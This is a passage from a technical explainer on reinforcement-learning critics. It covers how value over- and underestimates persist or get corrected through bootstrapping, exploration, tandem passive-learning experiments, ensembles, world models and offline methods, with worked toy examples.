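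When the critic underestimates R, a greedy agent always takes L and receives the reward of 1 that the critic predicts. The critic's estimates fit every observed transition and are exactly right for the agent's own policy, which earns 0.9 from S1. Only the estimate for R is wrong, and because the agent never takes R, it never observes the transition that would correct that estimate.

The agent therefore collects the data that correct its overestimates but tends to miss the data that would correct its underestimates. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes how deep agents learning online choose overestimated actions more often and correct the extrapolation errors with the new data. In off-policy learning, the behaviour policy lags behind the learned one, which delays the correction somewhat. An underestimate lasts only if it makes the agent rank the action below another. If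 the critic rated R at 2 instead of 3, the agent would still choose R and soon correct the estimate.

Exploration can correct the estimate of an underrated action. An epsilon-greedy agent with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ picks one of the two actions at random in a tenth of its visits to S2, so it takes R about once in 20 visits. The first try raises R's estimate from −1 to 1, equal to L's, and the second raises it to 2. From then on R is the greedy choice, and the estimates rise to 3 for R and 2.7 for S1. Exploration works much less well when the agent must take several underrated actions in a row to reach the reward. Five such random choices in a row, each with probability 0.05, would occur in about one attempt in 3.2 million.

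TD3 and SAC deliberately lower their value estimates by using the smaller of two critics' estimates, which makes underestimates more likely. The policy then concentrates near the peak of the lower estimate, and only actions far from that peak could show that the true maximum lies elsewhere. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (2019) calls this "pessimistic underexploration". SAC's entropy bonus reduces the problem by keeping the policy somewhat spread out. An estimate that is too high instead leads the agent to try the overvalued actions, and the resulting data corrects the estimate. But the agent must take at least one bad action for each correction, and *Improving Actor-Critic Training with Steerable Action-Value Approximation Errors* (2024) warns that aggressive optimism is risky where the size of the overestimation is poorly understood.

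### Why bootstrapping can defeat correction

The agent corrected R quickly because R ends the episode, so its target is only the recorded reward. In *DisCor*, Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) take this as the standard case of corrective feedback, in which acting on a wrong estimate produces the data that correct it. Their model is a contextual bandit, in which each episode has a single decision. The agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, observes its true value, and moves the estimate towards it.

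In longer problems, most targets include another estimate, so visits to S1 cannot correct its value while the estimate for R remains at 5. If the values are stored in a table, this only delays the correction, as long as the agent keeps trying every state-action pair. If the estimates share weights, the correction can take very long or never happen.

To track this, Kumar and colleagues define the value error at training round $k$ as

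$$\mathcal{E}_k = \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_k}}\big[\,|Q_k - Q^*|\,\big]$$

where $Q_k$ is the critic, $Q^*$ holds the best achievable values, and $d^{\pi_k}$ weights each pair by the current policy's discounted visits. This differs from the value error used so far, which compares the critic with the value of a given policy. With R overrated at 5, the current policy visits (S1, $a$) and (S2, R) in the ratio 1 to 0.9, the errors there are 3.6 and 5, and $\mathcal{E}$ is about 4.3. With R underrated at −1, $\mathcal{E}$ is about 0.95, all of it from S1. A comparison with the agent's own policy would give zero in that case, so the choice of $Q^*$ lets the measure register a missed opportunity. Only someone who already has the optimal values can compute it, however, which restricts it to small test problems.

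### The seven-state tree

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the failure with a binary tree of seven states, with a root, two middle states and four leaves. One action leads to the left child and the other to the right. Any action at a leaf ends the episode with a reward. The critic's features divide the states into two groups, and an update at one state also changes the estimates of the others in its group.

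Every episode starts at the root. An agent that chooses at random visits each middle state in half of the episodes and each leaf in a quarter. Discounting lowers the leaves' weight further: at $\gamma = 0.9$, each leaf has about 0.2 times the root's weight. Robohub's *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (2020), by the same researchers, cites discounting as the reason leaves are the least frequent states.

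1. The leaf estimates start out wrong. Only updates at the leaves have correct targets, because only they consist of a recorded reward.
2. The middle states take their targets from the leaves, and the root takes its targets from the middle states, so both learn wrong values.
3. The root and middle states receive most of the weight per state, so the critic fits their wrong targets closely.
4. Through the shared features, these updates also shift estimates elsewhere in the tree, including some that were already correct.

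The occasional leaf update moves the critic's values in the right direction, but the more frequent updates higher up can undo it before the next one arrives. If training instead starts at the leaves and works upwards, each level trains on correct targets from the level below, and the same critic learns the right values in a few rounds. So the features can represent a good solution, and whether training finds it depends on the order and weighting of the updates.

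### The exponential lower bound

A theorem extends the argument to deeper trees. Kumar and colleagues state that there are problems with about $2^H$ states, two actions, and features that represent $Q^*$ almost perfectly, on which Q-learning needs on the order of $\gamma^{-H}$ rounds to converge, if it converges at all. The bound covers training on the current policy's visits and training on a buffer that mixes the visits of all past policies. Its assumptions are specific:

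- The problem is a deterministic binary tree with $H$ levels. One action at one leaf pays 1, and everything else pays 0.
- The critic is linear, with a number of features that grows roughly as $H^2$, far fewer than the number of states.
- Each round fits the targets exactly, by weighted least squares over all transitions, so neither sampling noise nor missing data plays a part.
- The policy gives every action some minimum probability.
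- The weights start at or near zero.

In the proof, the reward can affect the weights only through one leaf, whose share of the visits shrinks exponentially with depth. Each round therefore changes the weights only slightly, though they must change by a fixed total amount.

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $\gamma^{-H}$ is 2.7 for a tree of 100 levels, but about 23,000 for 1,000 levels. Kumar and colleagues also account for the chance that a random action leads off the path. With a minimum action probability of 1%, the factor for 1,000 levels rises to several hundred million.

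The preprint's proof has a weak step, which bounds the inverse of a matrix using the matrix's overall size when a valid bound needs its smallest singular value. The step would also apply to a critic with a separate entry for every state-action pair, since such a critic satisfies the assumption on features. But with an exact fit, that critic would learn the leaf's reward in one round, however rare the leaf, and all the values in $H$ rounds. Any exponential delay must therefore come from the shared features, which the inequality does not use. The theorem describes a plausible mechanism, but its rate is less certain than its wording suggests.

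The result also concerns an underestimate. With weights near zero, the critic assigns the rewarding path a value of about 0, and the reward's value spreads slowly from the leaf to the root. A proof that overestimates can persist even when an agent tries to exploit them would need a different starting point.

### Errors that rise with visits

The experiments in *DisCor* are closer to ordinary training, since the critic is a neural network with two hidden layers. The main problems are grid worlds of 16 by 16 cells, small enough to compute $Q^*$ exactly. Kumar and colleagues gave the algorithm every transition in the problem and varied only the weight of each, so poor exploration and missing data cannot explain the results.

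One test measured whether errors grew at the states the policy visited most, using the cosine similarity between the change in error over a training round and the policy's visit frequencies. A positive similarity means that errors tended to rise at the most visited states, and a negative one means that they tended to fall there. For a bandit trained on true values, the similarity stayed negative, as corrective feedback predicts, until learning converged at about round 25, and then hovered around zero. For Q-learning on the grid, the similarity was positive for long stretches.

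This kind of correlation doesn't establish the cause. A greedy policy moves toward states with high estimates, so rising overestimates could cause visits as well as result from them. But the bandit's policy also followed its estimates, and its errors fell, so the bootstrapped targets are the more likely cause.

The consequences differed with the weighting:

- With the current policy's visits as weights, the value error fell quickly and then settled well above zero, although the network could represent a better solution.
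- With a mixture of past policies' visits, as in a replay buffer, training got stuck less often. But the error rose abruptly several times, and returns fell with it, even after the policy had come close to optimal.
- With sparse rewards and the same buffer weighting, the agent failed to learn, and the error often jumped.

These problems are small, with four random seeds each, and for a network, a state with almost no weight is hardly different from an absent one. But they show that having a transition in the data is not enough to correct an error. The agent's behaviour corrects a bootstrapped error if the state-action pairs that cause it receive enough updates and the network can correct their values without making others worse. According to Robohub, Q-learning did best in earlier tests with equal weight on all pairs. This fits the tree example, because equal weights give each leaf as many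 updates as the root. Kumar and colleagues' remedy gives more weight to transitions whose targets are likely to be accurate.

### When generalisation raises untried actions

In the tree, shared weights spoil the correction of states the agent visits. They can also create new errors at pairs it has never tried. In a table, the estimate for an untried pair keeps its initial value, so the damage is limited. A network changes that estimate whenever it learns about something similar. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* separates the influences with an approximation that holds for small updates:

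$$Q_{\text{new}} \approx Q + \eta\, K D\,(\mathcal{T}^*Q - Q)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\mathcal{T}^*Q$ holds the Q-learning targets, and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds each state-action pair's share of the data. Each entry of $K$ measures how strongly an update at one pair moves the estimate at another. A pair missing from the data has a zero entry in $D$, so its own TD error has no effect, but updates at other pairs still move its estimate through the off-diagonal entries of $K$. If those updates raise its estimate, the targets that use it rise too. The next update then raises it again, and the estimates can diverge.

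The S1–S2 example shows the loop if we change it so that (S1, $a$) and (S2, R) share a weight $w$, with features 1 and 2 respectively. L has its own weight and a correct estimate of 1. R gives a reward of 0, the agent has never tried it, and $w$ starts at 0.

Training fits S1 to its target of $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, so $w$ becomes 0.9. This raises R's estimated value to 1.8, above L's. The next target for S1 is $0.9 \times 1.8 = 1.62$, which raises R's value to 3.24, and every further round multiplies $w$ by 1.8. The critic fits its frozen targets perfectly after each round, so the training loss can't be used to detect that the whole rise comes from an action absent from the data.

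A greedy agent would try R as soon as its estimate passed 1, and would receive 0. How soon this stops the rise depends on what else is in the buffer. Let $p$ be the share of S1 transitions among those for S1 and R. A least-squares fit to both then gives

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{1.8\,p}{4 - 3p}\;w$$

which shrinks only if $p$ is below 5/6. There must be more than one R transition for every five S1 transitions. An agent with an almost empty buffer reaches that ratio at once. If the buffer already holds 1,000 episodes in which the agent took L, it must choose R in more than 250 new episodes, all without reward, before the estimates start to fall.

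Even then the correction does not last, because one weight cannot give S1 a value of 0.9 and R a value of 0. If the buffer keeps everything, new episodes with L dilute the evidence against R until R looks better again, and the agent ends up choosing R in about one episode in five. A critic with separate weights for S1 and R would correct the error permanently after a few tries.

Real agents show a milder form of this. *For SALE* (2023) gave a critic extra inputs, a learned summary of the state and action together, and trained it on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Performance improved overall, but at several points reward dropped sharply as the estimated values jumped. The sizes of the added inputs and the replay buffer both affected how stable the estimates were. The paper suggests that a larger action input makes the critic extrapolate more wildly to unknown actions. Because interaction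 eventually corrects such errors, it concludes that the estimates only need to stay stable until then. It therefore limits the next-state estimate in each target to the range of values estimated on the data.

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the loop that starts with a reward. Many deep Q-networks process the screen through shared layers, with a separate output for each action. These layers produce nearly the same features for two consecutive game frames $s$ and $s'$. When action $a$ in $s$ earns a reward, training raises $Q(s,a)$, which also raises $Q(s',a)$ because the features are so similar. The maximum at $s'$ then tends to select $a$ again, and the target $r + \gamma Q(s',a)$ grows as if the reward would repeat forever.

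If the two estimates rise together, they approach $r/(1-\gamma)$. For a single reward of 1 with no reward after it, the true value is 1, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ the limit is 100. At that limit the TD error on the replayed transition is zero, so the loss doesn't show that the estimate is 100 times the true value.

On the Atari game *Alien*, Chen and colleagues counted how often the best-rated next action matched the recorded one. With 18 actions and batches of 32, chance alone would give about 1.8 matches per batch, and the count was consistently higher. The loop may not be the cause, because in a maze game the best move is often to keep going in the same direction. They also tested the loop more directly by barring the target from reusing the recorded action after a reward. Returns clearly improved on *Alien*, but on three other games they changed little and were sometimes slightly worse,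 so the evidence that the loop is a practical problem comes from one game. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the more frequent rewards in *Alien*.

Acting can also break this loop, because the agent tends to choose the action whose value is inflated. If it repeats $a$ at $s'$ and receives no reward, training on the new transition lowers $Q(s',a)$, which then lowers the target for $s$. This requires that the agent reach $s'$ often enough, relative to the number of updates on old data, and that the network can give $s$ and $s'$ different values.

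### How an actor finds the critic's errors

Because an actor follows the critic's slope uphill, it is good at finding actions whose estimates are too high.

Suppose the true value of action $x$ in some state is $-x^2$, so the best action is 0. The critic estimates the value as $-x^2 + gx$, where $g$ is a small error in slope. If $g$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, the critic's error at any fixed action is zero on average. But the actor moves to the peak of the estimate at $x = g/2$, where the estimate is $g^2/4$ and the true value is $-g^2/4$. The critic therefore overestimates the value of that action by $g^2/2$, whatever the sign of $g$. With $g = 1$ the overestimate is 0.5, or 3.5 for a robot arm with seven joints and the same slope error in each.

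*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) measured critic errors on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. It tracked 1,000 state-action pairs during training and estimated the true value of each from three simulated runs. The critic that had guided the policy overestimated these values. A control critic, trained from scratch on independent data to evaluate the same policies, did not have the same upward bias, although its squared error tended to grow as the policy moved away from the original behaviour. The bias therefore came from optimising the policy against its own critic. Because the dataset was fixed, no new experience could correct it.

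An agent that acts in the environment has a better chance of correcting the critic's errors. When it takes the action at a false peak in the critic's estimates, it receives less than estimated, and the peak moves. But the agent corrects errors only at the states it visits. At old states that remain only in the buffer, such as the cyclist's bridge, the actor can settle on an overrated action that the agent never takes, so nothing corrects the estimate.

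### When the actor gets no useful signal

The actor's dependence on the critic's slope can also preserve an error when the data are good. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud show this with an almost trivial task in *The Problem with DDPG* (2019). The agent starts at position 0 on a line and moves by at most 0.1 per step. Stepping to the left of 0 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent takes a random action in a tenth of the steps, so every episode has at least a 5% chance of success on the first move.

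After 100,000 steps, DDPG still failed in about 1% of 10,000 runs. In every failed run, the actor had settled on moving right by 0.1 in all states. Rewarded transitions kept arriving and made up about 6 of every 5,000 samples used in training, so exploration was not the problem. Success depended on when the first reward came. All runs succeeded if it came within the first 50 steps, but only 87% did if none had come after 1,600 steps. In a variant without rewards, the actor drifted quickly to one of its two extreme actions because the untrained critic had a slope.

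Once the actor is stuck at the right-hand limit, the following critic fits all the data:

$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s + a < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The target is 1 for a step that earns the reward. For any other step it is $0 + \gamma Q(s', 0.1) = 0$, because the actor would move right again and never earn the reward. The TD error is therefore zero on every transition, and the critic's estimates are correct for the current policy. They are badly wrong for the best policy, however. Moving right by 0.05 and then left by 0.1 earns the reward one step late, so the best achievable value of the first move is $\gamma$, but the critic's estimate is 0.

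The actor cannot improve either, because it follows the critic's slope at $a = 0.1$, where that slope is zero. The critic already assigns a value of 1 to a step to the left, but the actor's update uses only the slope at its own action. When Matheron and colleagues replaced the behaviour policy with the optimal one after 20,000 steps, runs that were already stuck stayed stuck, which confirmed that better data would not help.

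Overestimation is not a major cause of this failure, and approximation error usually prevents the failure. The actor drifts to the right in about half of all runs, but only 1% fail, because the critic network usually smooths the jump in its value estimates into a slope that leads the actor back to the reward. In the failed run that the paper examines, the estimates instead dipped between the actor's action and the rewarded ones.

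More experience helps only if the actor's update takes other actions into account. Matheron and colleagues changed DDPG to sample 100 actions and train the actor towards the one with the highest estimated value. The success rate quickly reached 100%. SAC, whose random actor samples a range of actions, also solved the task. TD3 updates its actor in the same way as DDPG, so it should be able to fail in the same way. On versions of two standard robot simulations with sparse rewards, the sampling variant again did better than DDPG, although extrapolation error and overestimation may contribute to the difference in tasks of that size.

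## Experiments that separate the causes

An agent that learns from its own experience influences its data, targets and network weights together, so it is hard to tell which caused a failure. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) separated these possible causes by training two agents on the same data, which only one of them gathered. They took the idea from a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, in which two young animals saw the same scenes but only the one that controlled the pair's movements developed adequate vision.

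### Two agents, one stream of data

The active agent is a Double DQN. This variant of DQN picks the next action with the current network and estimates its value with the target network:

$$y = r + \gamma\,Q_{\theta'}\big(s',\,\arg\max_{a'} Q_\theta(s',a')\big)$$

The passive agent has the same architecture and learning rule as the active agent but starts from different random weights. Whenever the active agent trains on a batch from its replay buffer, the passive agent trains on the same batch. The passive agent never adds anything to the buffer and acts only in evaluation runs. Training lasts 200 rounds of a million environment steps each, and each round ends with a separate evaluation of both agents.

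The passive agent generally did much worse than the active one, though the two should do about equally well if only the content of the data mattered. Ostrovski and colleagues called this gap the "tandem effect". They ran the comparison on 57 Atari games and studied four closely: Breakout and Pong, which standard agents largely solve, and the harder Seaquest and Space Invaders. They found the same gap in small control tasks such as CartPole, in simplified Atari games, and with R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup had first reported such a failure in 2019, in the paper that introduced batch-constrained learning.

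The active and passive networks gave similar values to state-action pairs typical of the active policy, but their estimates for other actions were less closely related. After 100 million steps, their greedy actions differed in more than 75% of the states in the buffer, averaged over the 57 games. In about 12 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew during training. The passive network failed in more games than these, so growing overestimation cannot fully explain the failure.

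Frequent disagreement about the greedy action does not by itself mean that an agent plays badly. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that a single gradient update changes a DQN's greedy action in about 10% of states. In Pong, the figure was still about 5% late in training, when performance was no longer changing, so even a successful agent's greedy actions change often. The 75% figure shows how loosely the data determine which action looks best. The evidence of harm comes from the passive agent's scores.

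### Replacing the targets

Ostrovski and colleagues considered three possible causes: bootstrapping, the data distribution and function approximation. To test bootstrapping, they replaced parts of the passive agent's target with the active agent's choices or estimates.

| Network that picks the next action | Network that estimates its value | Passive estimates relative to active ones |
|---|---|---|
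| Passive | Passive | Too high |
| Passive | Active | No longer too high |
| Active | Passive | Lower |
| Active | Active | No longer too high |

The passive agent still did substantially worse than the active one in all four cases. In the last case, both networks trained on the same targets, and the active agent learned to play well from them. The passive agent failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games, such as Pong, which has only three actions and often lets a player recover from a bad one. Bootstrapping had amplified the overestimation, but removing the overestimation closed only a small part of the gap between the agents.

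A second set-up, the forked tandem, also removes the difference in initial weights. The researchers train one agent normally for a while, then copy it. The original stops learning but keeps generating data with its policy, and the copy continues to train on those data.

In this set-up, *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* replaced Q-learning first with Sarsa and then with Monte Carlo regression, which trains the critic on observed returns without bootstrapping. The paper reports in its appendix that the error on observed returns fell as intended, but the resulting policy's performance collapsed completely. The features that the copy inherited did not cause this, since a network that started this stage with fresh random weights fitted the returns about as well and never played better than chance.

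A critic can fit the returns in the S1–S2 log and still produce a bad policy. With Monte Carlo regression, the estimates for (S1, $a$) and L settle at the correct values of 0.9 and 1, but the log contains no return that would correct the estimate of 5 for R. The agent therefore still takes R, even though there is no bootstrapping to spread the error to S1.

### Which data help

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 18 actions, an epsilon-greedy agent takes any particular non-greedy action about once in 1,800 visits to a state. A higher $\varepsilon$ gives more data on these actions but also changes how well the active agent plays. Ostrovski and colleagues therefore reported the passive agent's score as a fraction of the active agent's. This fraction rose substantially as $\varepsilon$ increased from 0.001 to 0.1.

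By contrast, adding randomness to the environment through "sticky actions" left the gap largely unchanged. With sticky actions, the game sometimes ignores the agent's choice and repeats its previous action. This makes outcomes less predictable without making the agent choose a wider range of actions.

A larger buffer helped somewhat, mostly by delaying the passive agent's decline. The researchers let the passive agent draw on the latest 2 or 4 million transitions, while the active agent used only the latest million.

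The forked experiments compared different ways of fixing the data:

- With a frozen policy, the original agent supplied an endless stream of new transitions. The copy's performance decayed rapidly in all but the easiest games, although it had started out near-optimal and was learning from its own initial policy's data.
- With a frozen buffer, the copy trained only on the last million transitions from before the fork. Its performance also collapsed, but more slowly.
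- In a variant called "groundhog day", the original agent trained for a million steps, returned to its weights at the fork and started again, over and over. The copy did better than with a frozen policy, but not clearly better than with a frozen buffer.

A fixed set of transitions from many successive policies was therefore more useful than unlimited data from a single policy. On-policy data are well suited to evaluating the policy that produced them, but the copy's policy changes as soon as training shifts its estimates. The data then contain little information about the actions it now selects. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that a critic used for control needs data that overlap with the behaviour of the policy that results from training.

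In another test, both agents acted and filled separate buffers, and the formerly passive agent trained on a mixture of the two. When 10% to 20% of its training data were its own, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. These percentages are shares of the training samples (10% of a batch of 32 is about three transitions). The agent was still filling a whole buffer of its own, so the result does not show that an agent needs only a tenth of the usual interaction.

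### How the network generalises

The passive agent performed worse when it was given more updates for each update of the active agent, so a lack of training alone does not explain the gap between the two. Switching both agents to the Adam optimiser improved their scores but left the gap largely unchanged.

Training the passive network to copy the active network's estimates helped much more. At every stored state, the passive network received a target for every action, including those the active agent had not taken. The gap shrank greatly and closed in some games, though it remained in others. This suggests that much of the failure comes from actions that have no targets. Copying supplies no targets for states missing from the data, so those states may account for some of the remaining gap.

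The researchers varied network size on small control tasks. The gap between active and passive performance was smaller for wider networks and larger for deeper ones. They suggest that extra width reduces the need to tie rare actions to common ones, while extra depth favours simpler solutions that generalise too far. A sentence in the appendix reverses both correlations, apparently by mistake, since it describes them as consistent with the main CartPole result.

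In another experiment, the two agents shared the lower layers of their five-layer Atari networks, and only the active agent trained those layers. The more layers they shared, the better the passive agent did, and it matched the active agent when it trained only the final, linear layer. Further training of the features on inadequate data seems to cause much of the collapse. The sharing experiment alone doesn't show this, because the active agent may have learned better features. But in the forked set-up, every copy starts with the active agent's features, and the collapse was almost equally bad unless all layers except the last were frozen.

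Work on policy churn supports the same conclusion. Schaul and colleagues used the forked set-up on five games and found that neither fixed data nor Monte Carlo targets reduced churn much, whereas training only a linear layer reduced it sharply. An update on 32 transitions can change the preferred action in unrelated states.

An active agent's greedy actions also change frequently during training (policy churn), yet it learns successfully. Churn makes the agent try different actions, often enough that it needs no other exploration. When Schaul and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0 and had the agent act with a target network that changed only every 120,000 frames, performance collapsed in most of the games they tested. A passive agent's greedy actions change in a similar way, but it never gathers training data by acting on those changes, so it does not learn which ones were mistakes.

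### Does bootstrapping prevent correction?

Ostrovski and colleagues concluded that bootstrapping amplifies errors but is not their main cause. Kumar and colleagues had addressed a different question in the earlier *DisCor* paper, where they argued that bootstrapped targets can stop an agent from correcting its errors even when it gathers its own data.

| | Tandem experiments | *DisCor* experiments |
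|---|---|---|
| Question | Can an agent learn without choosing its data? | Does choosing its data let an agent correct its errors? |
| Transitions available | Those the active agent gathered | Every transition in the problem |
| Influence of the learner's policy on training | None | Determines how much weight each transition gets |
| Standard of comparison | The active agent's score | The best achievable values |

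The main findings are compatible. By acting in the environment, the agent collects data the critic was missing, but the critic must then train on that data enough for the correction to reach its value estimates for earlier states.

The difference in measures matters when interpreting the 50% mixture. The gap between the two agents closes when the passive agent plays as well as the active one, even if both play badly, so this comparison cannot detect errors that bootstrapping causes in both agents. The *DisCor* experiments have the opposite limitation, because they cannot show what happens when transitions are missing.

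The groups still disagree about how well an agent's own data corrects its critic's errors. Ostrovski and colleagues describe interaction as a powerful and mostly necessary stabiliser. Kumar and colleagues report that reweighting the stored transitions gave a final success rate 50% higher than SAC's on a set of robotic manipulation tasks. SAC was already gathering its own data, so this gain is evidence that interaction alone had left errors uncorrected.

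A later experiment shows that bootstrapping can cause large errors even when coverage is complete. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained critics on a "combination lock", a chain of states with two actions each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. The dataset covers the chain uniformly and does not depend on the critic.

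One experiment compared ordinary DQN with a version that adds up 64 recorded rewards before it uses an estimate. On a chain of 4,096 states, information about the goal has to pass through about 4,096 bootstrapped targets in ordinary DQN but only 64 in the 64-step version. The two had similar TD errors, but ordinary DQN had much larger value errors, and its performance fell faster as the chain grew longer. The value errors increased with distance from the goal. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates helped little.

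Bootstrapping and poor data coverage can each produce a bad critic without the other. The conclusion that bootstrapping only amplifies errors holds for the passive Atari agents, but not for every task.

*DR3* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) showed with data from two Atari games that the two causes also interact. It measured how similar the network's features became for consecutive state-action pairs. The similarity stayed low with Monte Carlo regression and with Sarsa using the recorded next actions. It kept rising when the targets used either next actions freshly sampled from the behaviour policy or the highest-rated next actions. Sarsa and the version with sampled actions estimate the same values, so the rise came from bootstrapping on actions that were not in the data, even though the behaviour policy could have taken them.

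This is consistent with the collapse of Sarsa in the tandem experiments. Sarsa can learn stable features and accurate values for the recorded state-action pairs while its estimates for other actions remain wrong. The greedy policy compares all the actions, so it may choose one with a wrong estimate.

### Ensembles whose members are mostly passive

Some exploration methods train an ensemble, a group of agents that share a replay buffer. In each episode, one member chooses all the actions, and every member can learn from the result. The aim is to explore more widely without using more environment steps. But with ten members, each generates only a tenth of its training data and learns passively from the data the others generate.

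*The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) compared individual ensemble members with an agent trained alone on 55 Atari games and four simulated robot tasks. The members did worse in most of the games and three of the robot tasks, although both had access to the same amount of data. Letting the members vote, or averaging their actions, often made up for the loss, so the problem could have gone unnoticed in earlier studies that reported only the combined policy's score.

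To find the cause, Lin and colleagues adapted the tandem set-up so that the active agent acted in 90% of episodes and the passive agent in 10%. Both trained on the same batches from one shared buffer. The passive agent did much worse than the active one, and the gap was roughly as large as the gap between the ensemble members and a single agent. The two gaps were also correlated across games.

This result can be reconciled with the earlier finding that 10% self-generated data helps greatly. In the earlier test, the learner filled a separate buffer and drew 10% of its training samples from it, whereas here it collects only 10% of the experience. The self-generated data in the earlier test also only reduced the gap, so a passive agent with 10% of its own data could still lag well behind.

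Both agents train on the same states and actions in the shared batches, so a difference in coverage cannot explain why only one does badly. The agents differ in how well the data match their own behaviour. Wider coverage still seems useful, because the members of a ten-agent ensemble did better than the 10% passive agent even though their data came from more, and probably more varied, policies.

Larger buffers reduced the gap on two of the robot tasks but did little to reduce it in the four Atari games tested. Using fewer ensemble members, or having them share more layers, improved individual performance but reduced the benefit of voting. Lin and colleagues therefore trained each member to also learn the other members' value functions. This reduced the performance loss in both Atari and robot control, which fits the tandem evidence that learned features matter.

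### Passive agents with world models

A world model is a network that learns to predict the next state and reward. An agent can train its actor and critic on experience generated by the model, including predicted outcomes of actions missing from the data. Passive learning might work better with a world model, because the rules of the environment do not depend on who gathered the data.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, tested this on 31 tasks using DreamerV3, a widely used agent with a world model. They compared three versions:

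- The active agent gathered data and trained on them as usual.
- The tandem agent started from different weights and trained on the same batches in the same order.
- The passive agent could sample the active agent's complete final buffer from the start.

The tandem and passive agents usually did worse than the active one, although some passive agents learned faster at first because they had immediate access to successful episodes. In a small maze, the places on the final active agent's path had a median of 650 visits in the buffer. The median was 54.5 for the passive agent and 37 for the tandem agent, and neither reached the goal. The world model also had larger prediction errors on these two agents' paths than on the active agent's path.

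The researchers then gave the tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every training step. It still performed worse than the active agent, slightly on one hopping task and significantly on a four-legged robot. So errors in the world model did not explain the whole gap. Differences between the policies also mattered, because each agent's policy determines which part of the imagined world it trains in.

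Training only on the second half of the active agent's buffer, which contained its most skilled behaviour, made the passive agent perform even worse. Passive agents did better with data from an agent that acted only to explore, and they generally outperformed that agent. On difficult tasks, though, the exploring agent spent too much time in irrelevant states, and a mixture of task reward and exploration bonus worked better.

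Adding 10% self-generated data at regular intervals was enough to restore the active agent's performance. Chen and colleagues reduced this share to an average of 5.67% with a rule for deciding when to interact. Every 5,000 steps, they compared the world model's error on four new episodes with its error on the stored data. If the ratio exceeded 1.35, the agent collected another 2,000 transitions. The 5.67% includes only the transitions added to the training data. The checks take about 800 more episodes in a run of a million steps, which could be a substantial burden on a real robot.

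### Is learning from fixed data always unstable?

Ostrovski and colleagues conjectured that deep reinforcement learning for control is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution. The conjecture excludes methods with "strong explicit regularization or additional inductive bias", that is, methods that deliberately restrict what the network can learn. Without this exclusion, later results would contradict it.

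*Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) describes a single agent that learned 40 Atari games from 400 million stored transitions. The data averaged 51% of human-level performance, and the trained agent reached 77.8%. With a larger, near-optimal dataset, it reached 114.1%. The method lowered the value estimates of unseen actions, predicted a distribution of returns and normalised the network's features. The main results come from one training run per setting. They show that instability on fixed data is avoidable, but they don't show that ordinary DQN avoids it, because ordinary DQN has none of these features.

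Changing the network can prevent some of the instability. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, analysed how an update at a recorded pair $x$ affects the estimate at the next pair $x^*$ in its target. Let $k(x^*,x)$ measure that effect, and $k(x,x)$ the effect on the recorded pair itself. With a single transition, the estimates diverge if

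$$\gamma\,k(x^*,x) > k(x,x)$$

The earlier example in which S1 and R share a weight meets this condition, with 1.8 on the left and 1 on the right. In one run with a real network, the researchers used steps 450 to 500 to predict that training would break down numerically at step 605, and it did.

Layer normalisation prevented this divergence. It rescales the signals inside the network and weakens the link between distant inputs. On a simulated walking task, it kept TD3's value estimates stable on fixed data without forcing the policy to imitate the data. This is strong evidence that the data distribution alone does not determine whether values diverge. But stable values did not guarantee good performance. When only 1% of the transitions remained, layer normalisation raised one conservative method's total score over nine tasks from 50 to 300, or about 33 per task. The best methods scored more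 than 90 per task on complete datasets.

Park and colleagues tested four standard methods on long robot tasks, and none solved all of them, even with a billion transitions and good coverage. Replacing one-step targets with targets built from several recorded rewards substantially improved performance on many of the tasks. The standard methods levelled off too early instead of collapsing, so the result is evidence of a limit on learning from fixed data more than of the conjectured instability.

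Most methods for fixed data now lower the value estimates of uncertain actions or keep the policy close to the data. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this conservatism the field's dominant design principle and notes that the standard formulation does not allow errors to be corrected through further interaction.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) showed that explicit conservatism is not essential. The paper's agent was competitive with leading conservative methods across 33 datasets. It trains on imagined sequences from several world models, often 64 to 512 steps long, and uses the critic's estimate only at the end of each sequence. At $\gamma = 0.99$, discounting multiplies that estimate by 0.53 after 64 steps and by 0.006 after 512. With short sequences,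 the method failed because of severe overestimation.

These sequences include actions that the data lack, unlike the stored returns used in Monte Carlo regression, so they address coverage as well as bootstrapping. The agent still depends on added structure. It cuts a sequence short when its world models disagree too much, and its memory lets it adapt to what it observes once deployed. Its success therefore narrows the conjecture but does not refute it.

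A simpler exception appeared in the tandem experiments when Ostrovski and colleagues replaced the passive Double DQN with QR-DQN, which learns the distribution of possible returns instead of only their average. The passive QR-DQN matched the active Double DQN on Space Invaders and outperformed it on Breakout. On the other two games, it performed worse or less stably than the passive Double DQN.

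## How to test a critic outside its training data

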